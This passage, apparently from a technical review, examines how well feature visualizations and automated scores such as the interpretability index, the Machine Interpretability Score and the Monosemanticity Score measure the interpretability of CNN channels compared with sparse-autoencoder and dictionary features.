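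These images are better evidence of variety than of polysemanticity. Red and green peppers, for example, look different but belong to one category. The method makes one image per cluster, so ten images do not mean that the unit responds to ten patterns. Because each starting point comes from photographs, the images also lose some of the independence from the dataset that makes visualizations useful, and the method can only find patterns that already appear among the unit's exemplars.

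Gorton's paired figures show a single image per unit, without any of these safeguards. A single image could make a polysemantic channel or SAE feature look more monosemantic than it is.

### Synthetic images against photographs

Researchers had published many visualizations before anyone tested whether they help people predict what activates a channel in the middle of a network. Borowski and colleagues tested this by repeating their forced-choice task with synthetic images as references. They generated these images using the method in *Feature Visualization*, with a diversity term. Participants still chose between two photographs.

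Participants answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. The follow-up experiment covered 80 channels and varied the number of reference images.

| References | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

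Both experiments used the same arrangement with nine of each, yet accuracy with synthetic images was 82% in one and 72% in the other, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The usefulness of synthetic images seems to depend more on the particular channels and participants than the usefulness of photographs does. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and ratings of how intuitive they were varied widely around a neutral average.

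One might object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the answer choices were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. I think that is right for this task, but it doesn't settle whether visualizations are better at separating causes from things that merely accompany them, which is supposed to be their strength.

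### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested whether feature visualizations help people identify what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, covering a different area of each with a square patch. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. If visualizations isolate causes, people who have seen them should know which area matters.

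The experiment covered 18 channels from nine layers. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk took part in each condition, and each person saw only one type of reference image. Two of the researchers also completed every condition to estimate the best performance to expect. The ranges are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Mechanical Turk participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
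| Photographs | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Some of each | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred outside the key area | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Every type of reference helped a little, and synthetic images helped no more than the others. Simple rules that used no references were almost as accurate. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area.

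If we assume, as in the correction for the forced-choice task, that people score at the 60% baseline when they don't recognize the pattern, they recognized it in only about 18% of trials. This is partly because the two patches sometimes had similar effects on the activation, which made those trials hard for anyone. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between the effects. A fixed square also can't cover exactly the feature that matters. These problems affect all five conditions, so they don't explain why synthetic images weren't better than photographs. The standard errors are small enough to rule out a large advantage for synthetic images, but not one of a few points.

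### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress. The circuit passes on the original unit's response if the input is a photograph and a different unit's response if it is a visualization, so the visualization of a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can show a donut. Changing the visualizations of the whole last layer in this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

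Their other method, which needs no such detector, adds units to ResNet50 with a threshold so high that they stay at zero for photographs. Visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the added units switch on during optimization and determine the image. All 512 units in one layer then gave almost the same image, with no change in the network's accuracy. Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, but the threshold example for SAE encoders above fails for the same reason without any tampering. An SAE learns its thresholds from activations on photographs, so its response to much larger activations is an extrapolation.

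To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualization for each output class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. The visualizations' similarity to the photographs stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, the activations for a cat visualization were about as different from those for a cat photograph as the activations for an airplane photograph would be.

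Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images, which seems too strong for the channels in this comparison. Their test used only output units, whose visualizations can differ from photographs in texture, colour and layout while still containing the features the last layers use. A curve channel in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it and responds to a much simpler pattern. The test would be easy to repeat for intermediate channels and SAE features, using each unit's exemplars in place of images from a class.

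Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose we know only which images activate a unit most and least, and the unit's activation on each. If we guess that its activation on every other image is halfway between the two, we are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes for which the rule does at least as badly. This limit applies to dictionary features as much as to channels, but it describes the worst case, and real units may be far more predictable. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that many are, at least near the ends of their range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining the visualizations with dataset examples.

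### MACO and more natural images

The method in *Feature Visualization* works less well on newer networks, where it tends to fill images with fine, high-frequency patterns. Fel and colleagues designed MACO (magnitude constrained optimization) to prevent this. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

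$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ are the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ are the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which converts them into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The target $L$ can be a channel's average activation, a dot product or an encoder's output, so the method works for both channels and dictionary features.

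Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covered-patch task. Their 174 participants judged output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People were significantly more likely to choose correctly with MACO images than with images from the older method, which did not help significantly more than seeing no images. However, the study had no condition with exemplar photographs, so MACO images may still be no better than those. Each output unit also stands for a single named class, which makes its pattern easier to guess than that of a channel in the middle of the network.

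Making visualizations look more natural can also hide what a channel responds to. If a channel responds to unusually fine texture, MACO can't make that texture stronger than it is in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may sometimes need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

### Missing comparisons for dictionary features

None of these experiments compared how well people understand visualizations of dictionary directions with how well they understand visualizations of channels. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues tested only channels, and the MACO experiment tested only output units. The earlier comparison of NMF features with channels in ResNet50 and VGG16 used photographs. Someone may have run the missing experiment elsewhere.

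In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used MACO to visualize SAE features. But every participant saw the synthetic image together with nine exemplars and their heatmaps, so we can't tell how much each contributed to performance. The heatmaps may account for much of the performance in the clicking task, since they already show where the feature is active in other photographs.

To separate these effects, a study would need to show some people only visualizations, others only photographs, and others both, for channels and SAE features from the same layers. It should include both encoder and decoder visualizations of each SAE feature, because a poor result for one might reflect the choice of target rather than the feature. It would also need a condition without references, since people reached 60% in the covered-patch task with no information about the channel.

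## Automated interpretability scores

Testing every feature of a large dictionary on people would take hundreds of thousands of responses. Automated scores replace the participants with a program that measures how similar images are, so they can cover every channel and dictionary feature in a layer. Klindt and colleagues applied such a score to a ResNet50 and found that SAE features scored higher than channels, but directions from simple k-means clustering scored higher still. The meaning of this ranking depends on what the score measures, and newer scores measure noticeably different things.

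### The interpretability index

Klindt and colleagues scored the directions in a layer as follows:

1. Run a set of images through the network and average the layer's activations over all positions, which gives one activation vector per image.
2. Choose the directions to score. These are either the channels themselves or directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means or a small SAE.
3. For each direction, find the five images with the highest response and measure how similar they are to each other.

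The result is the interpretability index:

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k), \qquad M = 5$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the top five images for direction $u$. The paper describes the index as an average over pairs, but the sum has $M^2$ terms and the printed formula divides by only $M$. The sum also includes each image's similarity to itself. Neither detail affects the ranking, because both change every direction's score in the same way. But they make the absolute values hard to interpret, and Klindt and colleagues give the values in arbitrary units.

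They tried three measures of similarity. The simplest compares the average colours of two images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a pretrained classifier such as AlexNet and compares the feature maps in several layers. The last measure is 1 if the images have the same class label and 0 if they don't.

All three compare whole images, so the index is higher when exemplars look alike overall, which isn't quite the same as sharing a pattern. For example, the top images for a curve detector might include a clock, a bowl and a car wheel, which share a curve but differ in most other ways. The detector would get a low score even if it responded only to curves.

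### Two patterns, two different scores

Klindt and colleagues also simulated the forced-choice task. Their simulated participant picks the query that is more similar to its closest match among nine exemplars. It doesn't use the least activating images, so it can't apply the exclusion strategy that gave people 60% accuracy without useful exemplars. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index for most comparisons because simulated accuracy was often close to 100%, which left little room for differences between directions.

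The two measures can give different results for a polysemantic channel. Suppose a channel responds equally to cat faces and car fronts. If nine exemplars are drawn at random, as in the human task, they will include both patterns in all but 1 of 256 draws on average. The simulated participant looks for the closest exemplar, so it will almost always be right even though the channel is polysemantic.

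The index scores this channel much lower. Five random exemplars most often split 3 to 2 between cats and cars. If three are cats and two are cars, the cats form three matching pairs and the cars form one, so 4 of the 10 pairs match. If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average over pairs is 0.4, compared with 1 for a channel that responds only to cats.

The index is therefore better at penalizing mixtures, but it doesn't distinguish a mixture from a vague pattern. Five moderately similar images, with a similarity of 0.4 for every pair, have the same average as the three cats and two cars. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses separate measures for these two problems. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's examples, and "polysemanticity" measures whether the examples contain several distinct meanings.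 The paper also compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

### Agreement with human choices

Klindt and colleagues validated their approach against the human responses that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for channels in 2023. They gave the simulated participant the same trials, with LPIPS as its measure of similarity, and checked whether it picked the same image as the person. They report agreement as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

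For an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, the AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones. The pattern was similar for InceptionV1 and for a ResNet50 trained on image captions. Klindt and colleagues therefore restricted their main comparison to an early layer. They call the measure a good first proxy. An AUC of 0.71 is clearly better than chance, but far too low for the measure to replace people.

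This check supports the index only indirectly, because it tests individual choices by the simulated participant, not the average similarity of five images. It also covers only channels, since no one had collected human responses for the other directions. If LPIPS makes different errors for channels and for fitted directions, this check wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet50

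The main comparison used the 256 channels of "layer 1" in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In PyTorch, a neural network library, "layer 1" is a block of layers whose output comes from the network's tenth layer.

K-means directions had a mean index of −0.0159, higher than that of channels, principal components, ICA directions or NMF directions. The best SAE had a mean of −0.0188, also higher than that of channels. Klindt and colleagues plot the channel scores but do not report their mean, so the exact gap between channels and either method is unknown.

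The scores are probably negative because LPIPS measures distance and its sign was reversed to measure similarity. If so, a score of zero would mean that the five images were identical, and the top images for a k-means direction were about 15% closer together than those for an SAE feature.

Klindt and colleagues also tried 128, 256 and 512 clusters, which made little difference to the index. Since 128 is only half the number of channels, the higher scores didn't require more directions than channels. They could come from misalignment without superposition, or from some other advantage of clustering. For example, k-means groups images with similar activations, and the index may be higher because it gives higher scores to groups of similar images.

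In another test, Klindt and colleagues split the channels at the median index and ran k-means on each half. The directions from both halves scored higher than the channels they came from, and the two sets of directions did not differ noticeably. The low-scoring channels therefore contained enough information to separate coherent groups of images.

The comparison is less informative about SAEs in general because Klindt and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 activation vectors, each averaged over a whole image, while Gorton used 5 billion vectors from individual positions. Averaging makes it less likely that only a few features are active at once, as SAEs assume. A photograph of a dog on grass under a blue sky might activate different features in different places, but its average vector contains all of them. An SAE trained on individual positions therefore has an easier problem. Klindt and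 colleagues tried several dictionary sizes and L1 penalties, and their best SAE result was −0.0188, so a single poor setting doesn't explain why k-means did better.

Klindt and colleagues also used the SAE to argue that the index measures more than similarity. Sharkey and colleagues had earlier trained the same kind of SAE on artificial data with known features and recorded how well it recovered them at different levels of sparsity. The index varied with sparsity in a similar way, so Klindt and colleagues suggest that it may be a good proxy for how well an SAE recovers the true features. This is only weak evidence, because many quantities could vary with sparsity like this.

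### Harder queries and the role of colour

Five top images can't show whether a direction responds to the same pattern at lower activations, so Klindt and colleagues repeated the simulated forced-choice task with less extreme images. In the hardest version, both the exemplars and the queries came from between the 45th and 55th percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell for both channels and k-means directions, but it remained higher for k-means directions at every difficulty level and with all three similarity measures.

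Their lead was largest when the simulated participant compared average colours and smallest when it compared class labels. Colour was also the main factor, and class labels a smaller one, when Klindt and colleagues mapped the top images by LPIPS distance. Much of the gain in this layer may therefore come from directions that sort images by colour.

Directions that track colour can be easy to understand, and it is reasonable for an early layer to represent colour. But they differ from the cases that motivated the search for dictionary features, such as a channel that responds to both cats and cars. A direction that tracked overall colour would also do well on harder queries without detecting any particular object or shape, because small colour differences would still predict which image activates it more. The result is good evidence that k-means directions are more predictable than channels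 in this layer, but we can't assume the same of object detectors in later layers.

### Adding pairs of channels

Dictionary methods usually mix many channels. To find out whether two are enough, Klindt and colleagues rescaled the channels to a common range of variation, added every possible pair, and measured what they call synergy:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a,b) = \mathrm{II}(a+b) - \max[\mathrm{II}(a), \mathrm{II}(b)]$$

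Positive synergy means the top images for the sum of two channels are more similar to each other than the top images for either channel alone. In the invented two-channel layer from earlier, the sum is 1.4 for a car front and 1 for each animal, so cars rank highest even though neither channel responds only to cars.

Most pairs in the ResNet50 had negative synergy, meaning that adding the channels usually made the top images less alike. But a good fraction had positive synergy, including some whose activations were uncorrelated, so even simple mixtures can score higher than their parts. It is less clear how many of these pairs are meaningful. The 256 channels form 32,640 pairs and each score comes from only five images, so some pairs would score well by luck, especially those with the highest synergy, which Klindt and colleagues chose as illustrations.

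They also found that channels with a high index gained less from their best partner, and concluded that adding another channel dilutes a pattern that is already clear. This may be true, but the formula would produce the same trend without any dilution. It subtracts the channel's own index whenever that is the higher of the two, which lowers the measured gain more for channels with a high index.

Channels whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer tended to have a lower interpretability index than channels that were active when others were quiet. Klindt and colleagues connect this to ReLU, which leaves some channels to represent certain images almost alone. Such channels would be harder for a dictionary to improve on.

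### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which agrees with people much more closely. It also simulates the forced-choice task, but it uses both the most and the least activating images and gives a probability of answering correctly instead of a single choice.

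The method first compares a query $q$ with the strongly activating references $E^+$ and the weakly activating references $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

where $s$ is the average similarity between the query and the nine images in a set. The probability of choosing the correct query $q^+$ over the wrong one $q^-$ is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the simulated participant is. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The similarity comes from DreamSim, which compares images using several vision models fine-tuned to match human judgments of similarity.

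Zimmermann and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to match the human scores for 5% of the channels and neurons in the 2023 data, and report a value of 0.16. The printed formula multiplies by $\alpha$, which can't be quite right. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above about 0.65, but some units score 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 would give scores in the reported range.

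The MIS averages similarity to the references, so it penalizes mixtures that an observer could easily handle by looking for the closest exemplar. The table compares the two approaches for channels that respond equally to several unrelated patterns. Its MIS calculation assumes a similarity of 0.6 between images of the same pattern and 0.2 between all others, and treats $\alpha$ as a divisor.

| Unrelated patterns | Expected share of matching pairs | Accuracy when choosing by closest exemplar | Approximate MIS |
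|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 33% | 98.7% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 20% | 93.3% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10% | 80.6% | 0.56 |

In the earlier example, 4 in 10 pairs match because the split is 3 to 2. The 50% in this table is the average over all possible splits, including the occasional panel with only cats or only cars.

### How well the MIS predicts human performance

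The human data cover 767 units, and the accuracy for each unit is an average over about 30 people. Across these units, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. This is close to the highest correlation these data allow, because chance variation in so few responses per unit would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82.

Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS greatly reduced the correlation for individual units, to about 0.5. But LPIPS was as good as DreamSim for ranking whole networks, with a correlation of 0.98 between average scores and average human accuracy. Averaging over many units removes much of the noise, so the averages that Klindt and colleagues report could be sound even if LPIPS is unreliable for single directions, as long as its errors don't favour one kind of direction.

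Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the MIS on channels in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 that people had not yet judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring channels in each network. The average score was 0.99 for the highest-scoring groups, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the lowest-scoring ones. Then 236 people completed the forced-choice task. As predicted, they did best on the high-scoring channels and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random channels in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data because the scores were calculated before people judged the channels.

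Because the MIS closely matches human performance, it also shares the weaknesses of the task it predicts. A high score could partly reflect how easy it is to rule out the wrong query using the least activating images. The score also describes only the extremes of a unit's range. Its references and correct queries come from the 200 most activating of about 1.28 million training images (less than the top 0.02%).

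Simpler statistics of a unit's activations don't predict human accuracy. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether channels were easier to understand if their activation was concentrated in one part of an image, or if they were active on fewer images. Neither property had a meaningful relationship with accuracy. We therefore can't treat sparse activation as evidence that an SAE feature is interpretable, and researchers have to measure the two separately.

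Automation made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest average, which supports the idea that its channels are an unusually hard baseline to beat. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from the least interpretable units. In some networks, a distinct group of units scored only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These units leave the most room for a dictionary to improve interpretability, which a sample of well-known InceptionV1 channels would not show.

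Wider layers also had higher scores, which the superposition hypothesis would predict if extra channels let features separate. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and the MIS was 0.94, but that figure came from only five groups of layers, and averaging within groups can make a weak trend look strong. The correlation was lower for batch normalization layers. Width also tends to increase with depth, so Zimmermann and colleagues treat the result as a hint.

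The MIS can score any direction, including an SAE feature, but Zimmermann and colleagues applied it only to channels and individual neurons. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about whether dictionary features are easier to understand. Using the MIS to compare features with channels would assume that it predicts human accuracy equally well for both. The trials that Colin and colleagues ran with NMF features could test this assumption without new participants.

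### The Monosemanticity Score and weak activations

Pach and colleagues introduced the Monosemanticity Score in 2025 for SAEs trained on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. It differs from the interpretability index and the MIS by including every image that activates a unit, not only the strongest ones. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, write it as

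$$\mathrm{MS}_u = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained image encoder produces for an image. The score is a weighted average of similarity, and a pair counts most when both images activate the unit strongly.

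Weak activations can outweigh strong ones in the Monosemanticity Score because they are so common. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 images, 100 cat photographs activate a channel at 1 and the other 9,900 images, which are varied, activate it at 0.05 on average. If pairs of cat photographs have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs 0.1, the channel scores only 0.11. An SAE feature that responds identically to the cats but is zero on everything else scores 0.6.

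| Pairs of images | Number of pairs | Total weight, channel | Total weight, SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| One cat and one other image | 990,000 | 49,500 | 0 |
| Two other images | 49,000,050 | about 122,500 | 0 |

People in a forced-choice task would see the same cats for both units and probably do equally well. The difference in scores comes entirely from the channel's weak responses. Penalizing these responses may be appropriate if the aim is to find units that respond to one pattern at every activation level. But it gives SAE features an advantage for being zero on most images, which could be mistaken for clearer exemplars. Whether this advantage should count depends on how much the weak responses affect later layers.

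Jacquier and colleagues provide some evidence that sparsity affects the score in practice. They trained SAEs with 32, 64 or 128 active features per image on a vision transformer. On ImageNet, the average Monosemanticity Score fell from 0.35 to 0.24 to 0.16 as the number of active features rose. Weaker and less relevant activations could explain this, but the features themselves may also have become more mixed.

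Jacquier and colleagues checked the score against class labels by measuring purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. Adding a penalty on features just outside the selected set raised both the score and purity for all three encoders they tested, so the two measures agree to some extent. With 32 active features in the vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 and purity from 0.24 to 0.38. However, curves appear in many classes, so even a perfectly monosemantic curve detector would have low purity. Purity is therefore a better check for object features than for features in early layers.

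The score also depends on which encoder measures similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compared three encoders and found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A unit that responded to random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3, which makes scores from different encoders hard to compare. This matters less when comparing channels with SAE features in one network, because the same encoder can score both.

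A researcher has to decide whether to measure similarity with the network under study or with a separate encoder. Jacquier and colleagues use the same encoder to train the SAE and to measure similarity. Pach and colleagues use a different one to measure similarity, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A separate encoder gives a more independent measure, but it may miss distinctions that matter to the network, such as fine differences in texture.

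Jacquier and colleagues study transformers, and they compare SAEs with other SAEs without scoring the original units. Their results help us understand the Monosemanticity Score, but we can't use them to determine how channels in a convolutional classifier would compare with SAE features.

### Scoring a feature by what else is active

Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no separate encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, where "active" means above the feature's average activation in the training data. To score a feature, they take pairs of images that activate it and measure how much the two sets overlap:

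$$\mathrm{TMS}_u = \text{average of } \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of features active on image $i$. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 5 and 6, they share two of six features, so the overlap is 0.33.

TMS is based on the idea that images of the same thing should activate similar sets of features. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a feature for bird wings, which would often be active together with features for beaks and feathers. A polysemantic feature would be active with a more varied set of features. In one SAE, they show a feature whose top images mix animals, textures, boats and food. Its TMS was only 0.05, but its Monosemanticity Score was about 0.3, higher than that of a feature with less mixed images.

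But a monosemantic feature can also activate alongside different features in different images. A feature for the colour red might respond to apples, cars and shirts, which activate different other features. It would get a low TMS despite having one clear meaning. The score therefore gives higher values to features tied to a typical scene or object than to general ones such as colours, textures and edges, which are common in the early layers of convolutional networks.

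The number of active features also affects the score. Two images that share only the feature under test have an overlap of 1/19 (0.053) if each activates ten features, and 1/127 (0.008) if each activates 64. In one of the two types of SAE that Filus and Pokuciński trained, the versions with ten active features scored clearly higher than those with more. Part of that difference may come from this arithmetic.

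Filus and Pokuciński validated the TMS mainly against other automated measures. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between the TMS and the Monosemanticity Score across features was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They attribute this partly to the high similarity between all CLIP embeddings.

They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing features. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognize 100 classes from the SAE's features, set the features most important for a class to zero, and recorded the fall in accuracy. The table shows the correlation between an SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy from removing one feature.

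| Network | TMS | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

These correlations are high, but each comes from only 18 SAEs that differ in how many features are active. When only ten features are active, each probably carries more information about a class than when 64 are, so removing one lowers accuracy more. Sparser SAEs could therefore have both higher scores and larger falls in accuracy even if the two are not directly linked. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active features would help separate these explanations.

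The DINOv3 model in this study is a convolutional network with a ConvNeXt backbone, although the SAEs used its general-purpose image features rather than those of a trained classifier. Filus and Pokuciński didn't score its channels, and a fair way to do so isn't obvious. If every channel exceeded its average on 40% of images, independently of the others, two random images would already have an overlap of 0.25, far above the average of 0.084 they report for one of their SAEs. Channels could therefore score higher simply because so many are active at once. Measuring the overlap between images in SAE features, even when scoring channels, would remove this problem, but it would also judge the SAE's features by a standard taken from the SAE itself.

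### Returning to the strongest images

*DUNE* (2026) modifies the Monosemanticity Score to produce the C-Score, which is better suited to comparing channels with the units that might replace them. The C-Score uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, so thousands of weak responses can't outweigh them. In the invented example with 100 cat photographs, the channel and the SAE feature would both score 0.6.

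It also compares only part of each image, using the network's activation vector at the position where the unit is most active. A curve on a clock and a curve on a bowl can therefore count as similar even if the photographs otherwise differ. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, weighted by how strongly each image activates the unit.

Because the score uses the network's own activations, it can only capture distinctions that the network already makes. This is sensible when the aim is to separate patterns within a layer, but it favors any method that groups activation vectors by similarity. The C-Score also ignores everything below the top 100 images, so a unit can score highly even if it responds to something quite different at moderate activations.

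## How the choice of directions and images affects the comparison

Dictionary features have done better than channels in Gorton's figures, in the forced-choice experiments of Colin and colleagues, and on the automated score of Klindt and colleagues. All three groups had to choose which directions to test and which images to show for each. Some of these choices could raise the scores of dictionary features even if the features were no more monosemantic than channels, while others could hide a real advantage.

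### One component out of ten

For each channel, Colin and colleagues fitted ten NMF directions to its top 300 images and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They rejected choosing a direction at random because they expect a channel to mix fewer than ten patterns, which would leave some directions with only noise. They also rejected choosing the direction that matters most to the class score, because they hadn't selected the channels that way. They argue that choosing by frequency favours neither side of the comparison.

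The rule is a sensible way to find out what a channel mostly responds to, but it treats channels and directions differently. The channels came from a roughly random sample, while each direction was chosen over nine others. The reason for rejecting a random choice of direction also limits the conclusion, because a dictionary for a whole layer can contain noisy directions too, and someone who picks features from it at random will sometimes get one.

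Suppose people score 78% on a channel with ten directions. Three of the directions are clear and would score 90%, and the other seven are leftovers that would score 65%. If the most common direction is one of the clear ones, it beats the channel by 12 points, but the average over all ten is 72.5%, which is 5.5 points below the channel. The experiment tests only the most common direction, so its result would be the same whether the other nine were good or bad.

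On the other hand, the most common direction may not be the clearest. NMF can use one direction for whatever all 300 images share, and that direction could often be the strongest even though its exemplars vary widely. In that case, the rule would have made dictionary features seem less interpretable. The study didn't test the other nine directions, so we can't tell whether the rule helped or hurt dictionary features in the comparison.

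The main argument for the design is that it compares matched pairs, whose members come from the same layer and the same pool of images and have similar influence on the output. Colin and colleagues measured how sensitive the class score was to each unit and found no significant difference in ResNet50 (p = 0.36) and slightly higher sensitivity for dictionary features in VGG16 (p = 0.001). The gain therefore doesn't come from easier layers or from directions that matter less to the output. However, matching doesn't remove the effect of choosing one direction out of ten.

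The shared pool also affects the channel and the directions differently. It contains only the 2,900 validation images that activate the channel most or least, which leaves out 94% of the 50,000. The channel's exemplars are unaffected, because all its strongest and weakest images are in the pool. But a direction that mixes many channels can respond strongly to an image that barely activates the original one. For example, a cat-face direction might also respond to foxes through its other channels. If foxes don't activate the original channel, they can't appear among the exemplars, and the direction looks more specific than it is.

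Colin and colleagues could reply that they wanted to know what the channel mixes together, so images that don't activate it are irrelevant. That is a good reply if the claim is about the channel, but a claim about the direction requires exemplars chosen from all the images.

Three changes would show how much these choices matter:

- Rank all 50,000 images along each direction, not only the 2,900 in the pool.
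- Test all ten directions, and weight each by the share of the 300 images on which it is strongest.
- Give channels the same choice. Take ten channels from the layer, put their activations on a common scale, and keep the one that is most often the strongest on the same 300 images.

If the winning channels in the last test also scored several points higher than the original ones, selection would explain part of the gain. For now, the experiments support the claim that a channel's main component is clearer than the channel itself, but not that a typical feature in a full-layer dictionary is clearer than a typical channel.

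### Features beside their nearest channels

Gorton did the reverse, starting from an SAE feature and finding the channel most similar to it. Gorton chose the features as interpretable examples but chose the channels only for their similarity to those features. This difference is enough to make the features look more interpretable.

Suppose features and channels are equally clear on average, with the same spread, and a feature's clarity correlates at 0.5 with that of its nearest channel. If we pick features that are two standard deviations clearer than average, their nearest channels will be only about one standard deviation clearer than average. The feature would then look clearer in most of the figures, even though neither kind is clearer overall. If we instead picked exceptionally clear channels and compared them with their nearest features, the channel would look clearer in most figures.

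Choosing the features at random would remove this bias but leave another. When a dictionary has eight features per channel, each channel is the nearest one to eight features on average, but a polysemantic channel may be the nearest to more because it takes part in representing more patterns. Suppose half the channels in a layer are monosemantic and each is nearest to four features, while the other half are polysemantic and each is nearest to twelve. A randomly chosen feature would then be paired with a polysemantic channel 75% of the time, so the paired channels would look less interpretable than the layer's channels are on average.

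Pairing is still enough to support Gorton's own claim that some interpretable features are invisible to anyone who looks at single channels. To find out how common these features are, a researcher would have to draw features and channels separately and at random. A simpler check would be to run the pairing in both directions, starting once from features and once from channels. If features look more interpretable only because the pairs were chosen by starting from features, the advantage should shift to channels when the pairing starts from them.

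### When the method and the score reward the same thing

K-means groups images by their activations, and the interpretability index is higher when the images look alike. If images with similar activations usually look alike, k-means will score well even if it hasn't found any features that the network uses.

The effect depends partly on how we rank images. Klindt and colleagues define a direction's response as a dot product in their main text, but two of their appendix analyses rank images by distance from the cluster's centroid. Ranking by distance restricts the top images much more than ranking by dot product does, and so does ranking by cosine similarity, which they used for clustering. For example, if five activation vectors each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the centroid, any two of them have a cosine of at least 0.8.

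A channel provides no such guarantee. Suppose a channel's top five activation vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the channel's axis. After ReLU, no activation is negative, so any two of these vectors are guaranteed a cosine of only 0.09 or more. The images all activate this channel strongly but can differ in every other channel. Comparing a centroid with a channel in this way therefore roughly means comparing images chosen for being close to a point with images chosen for being far along an axis.

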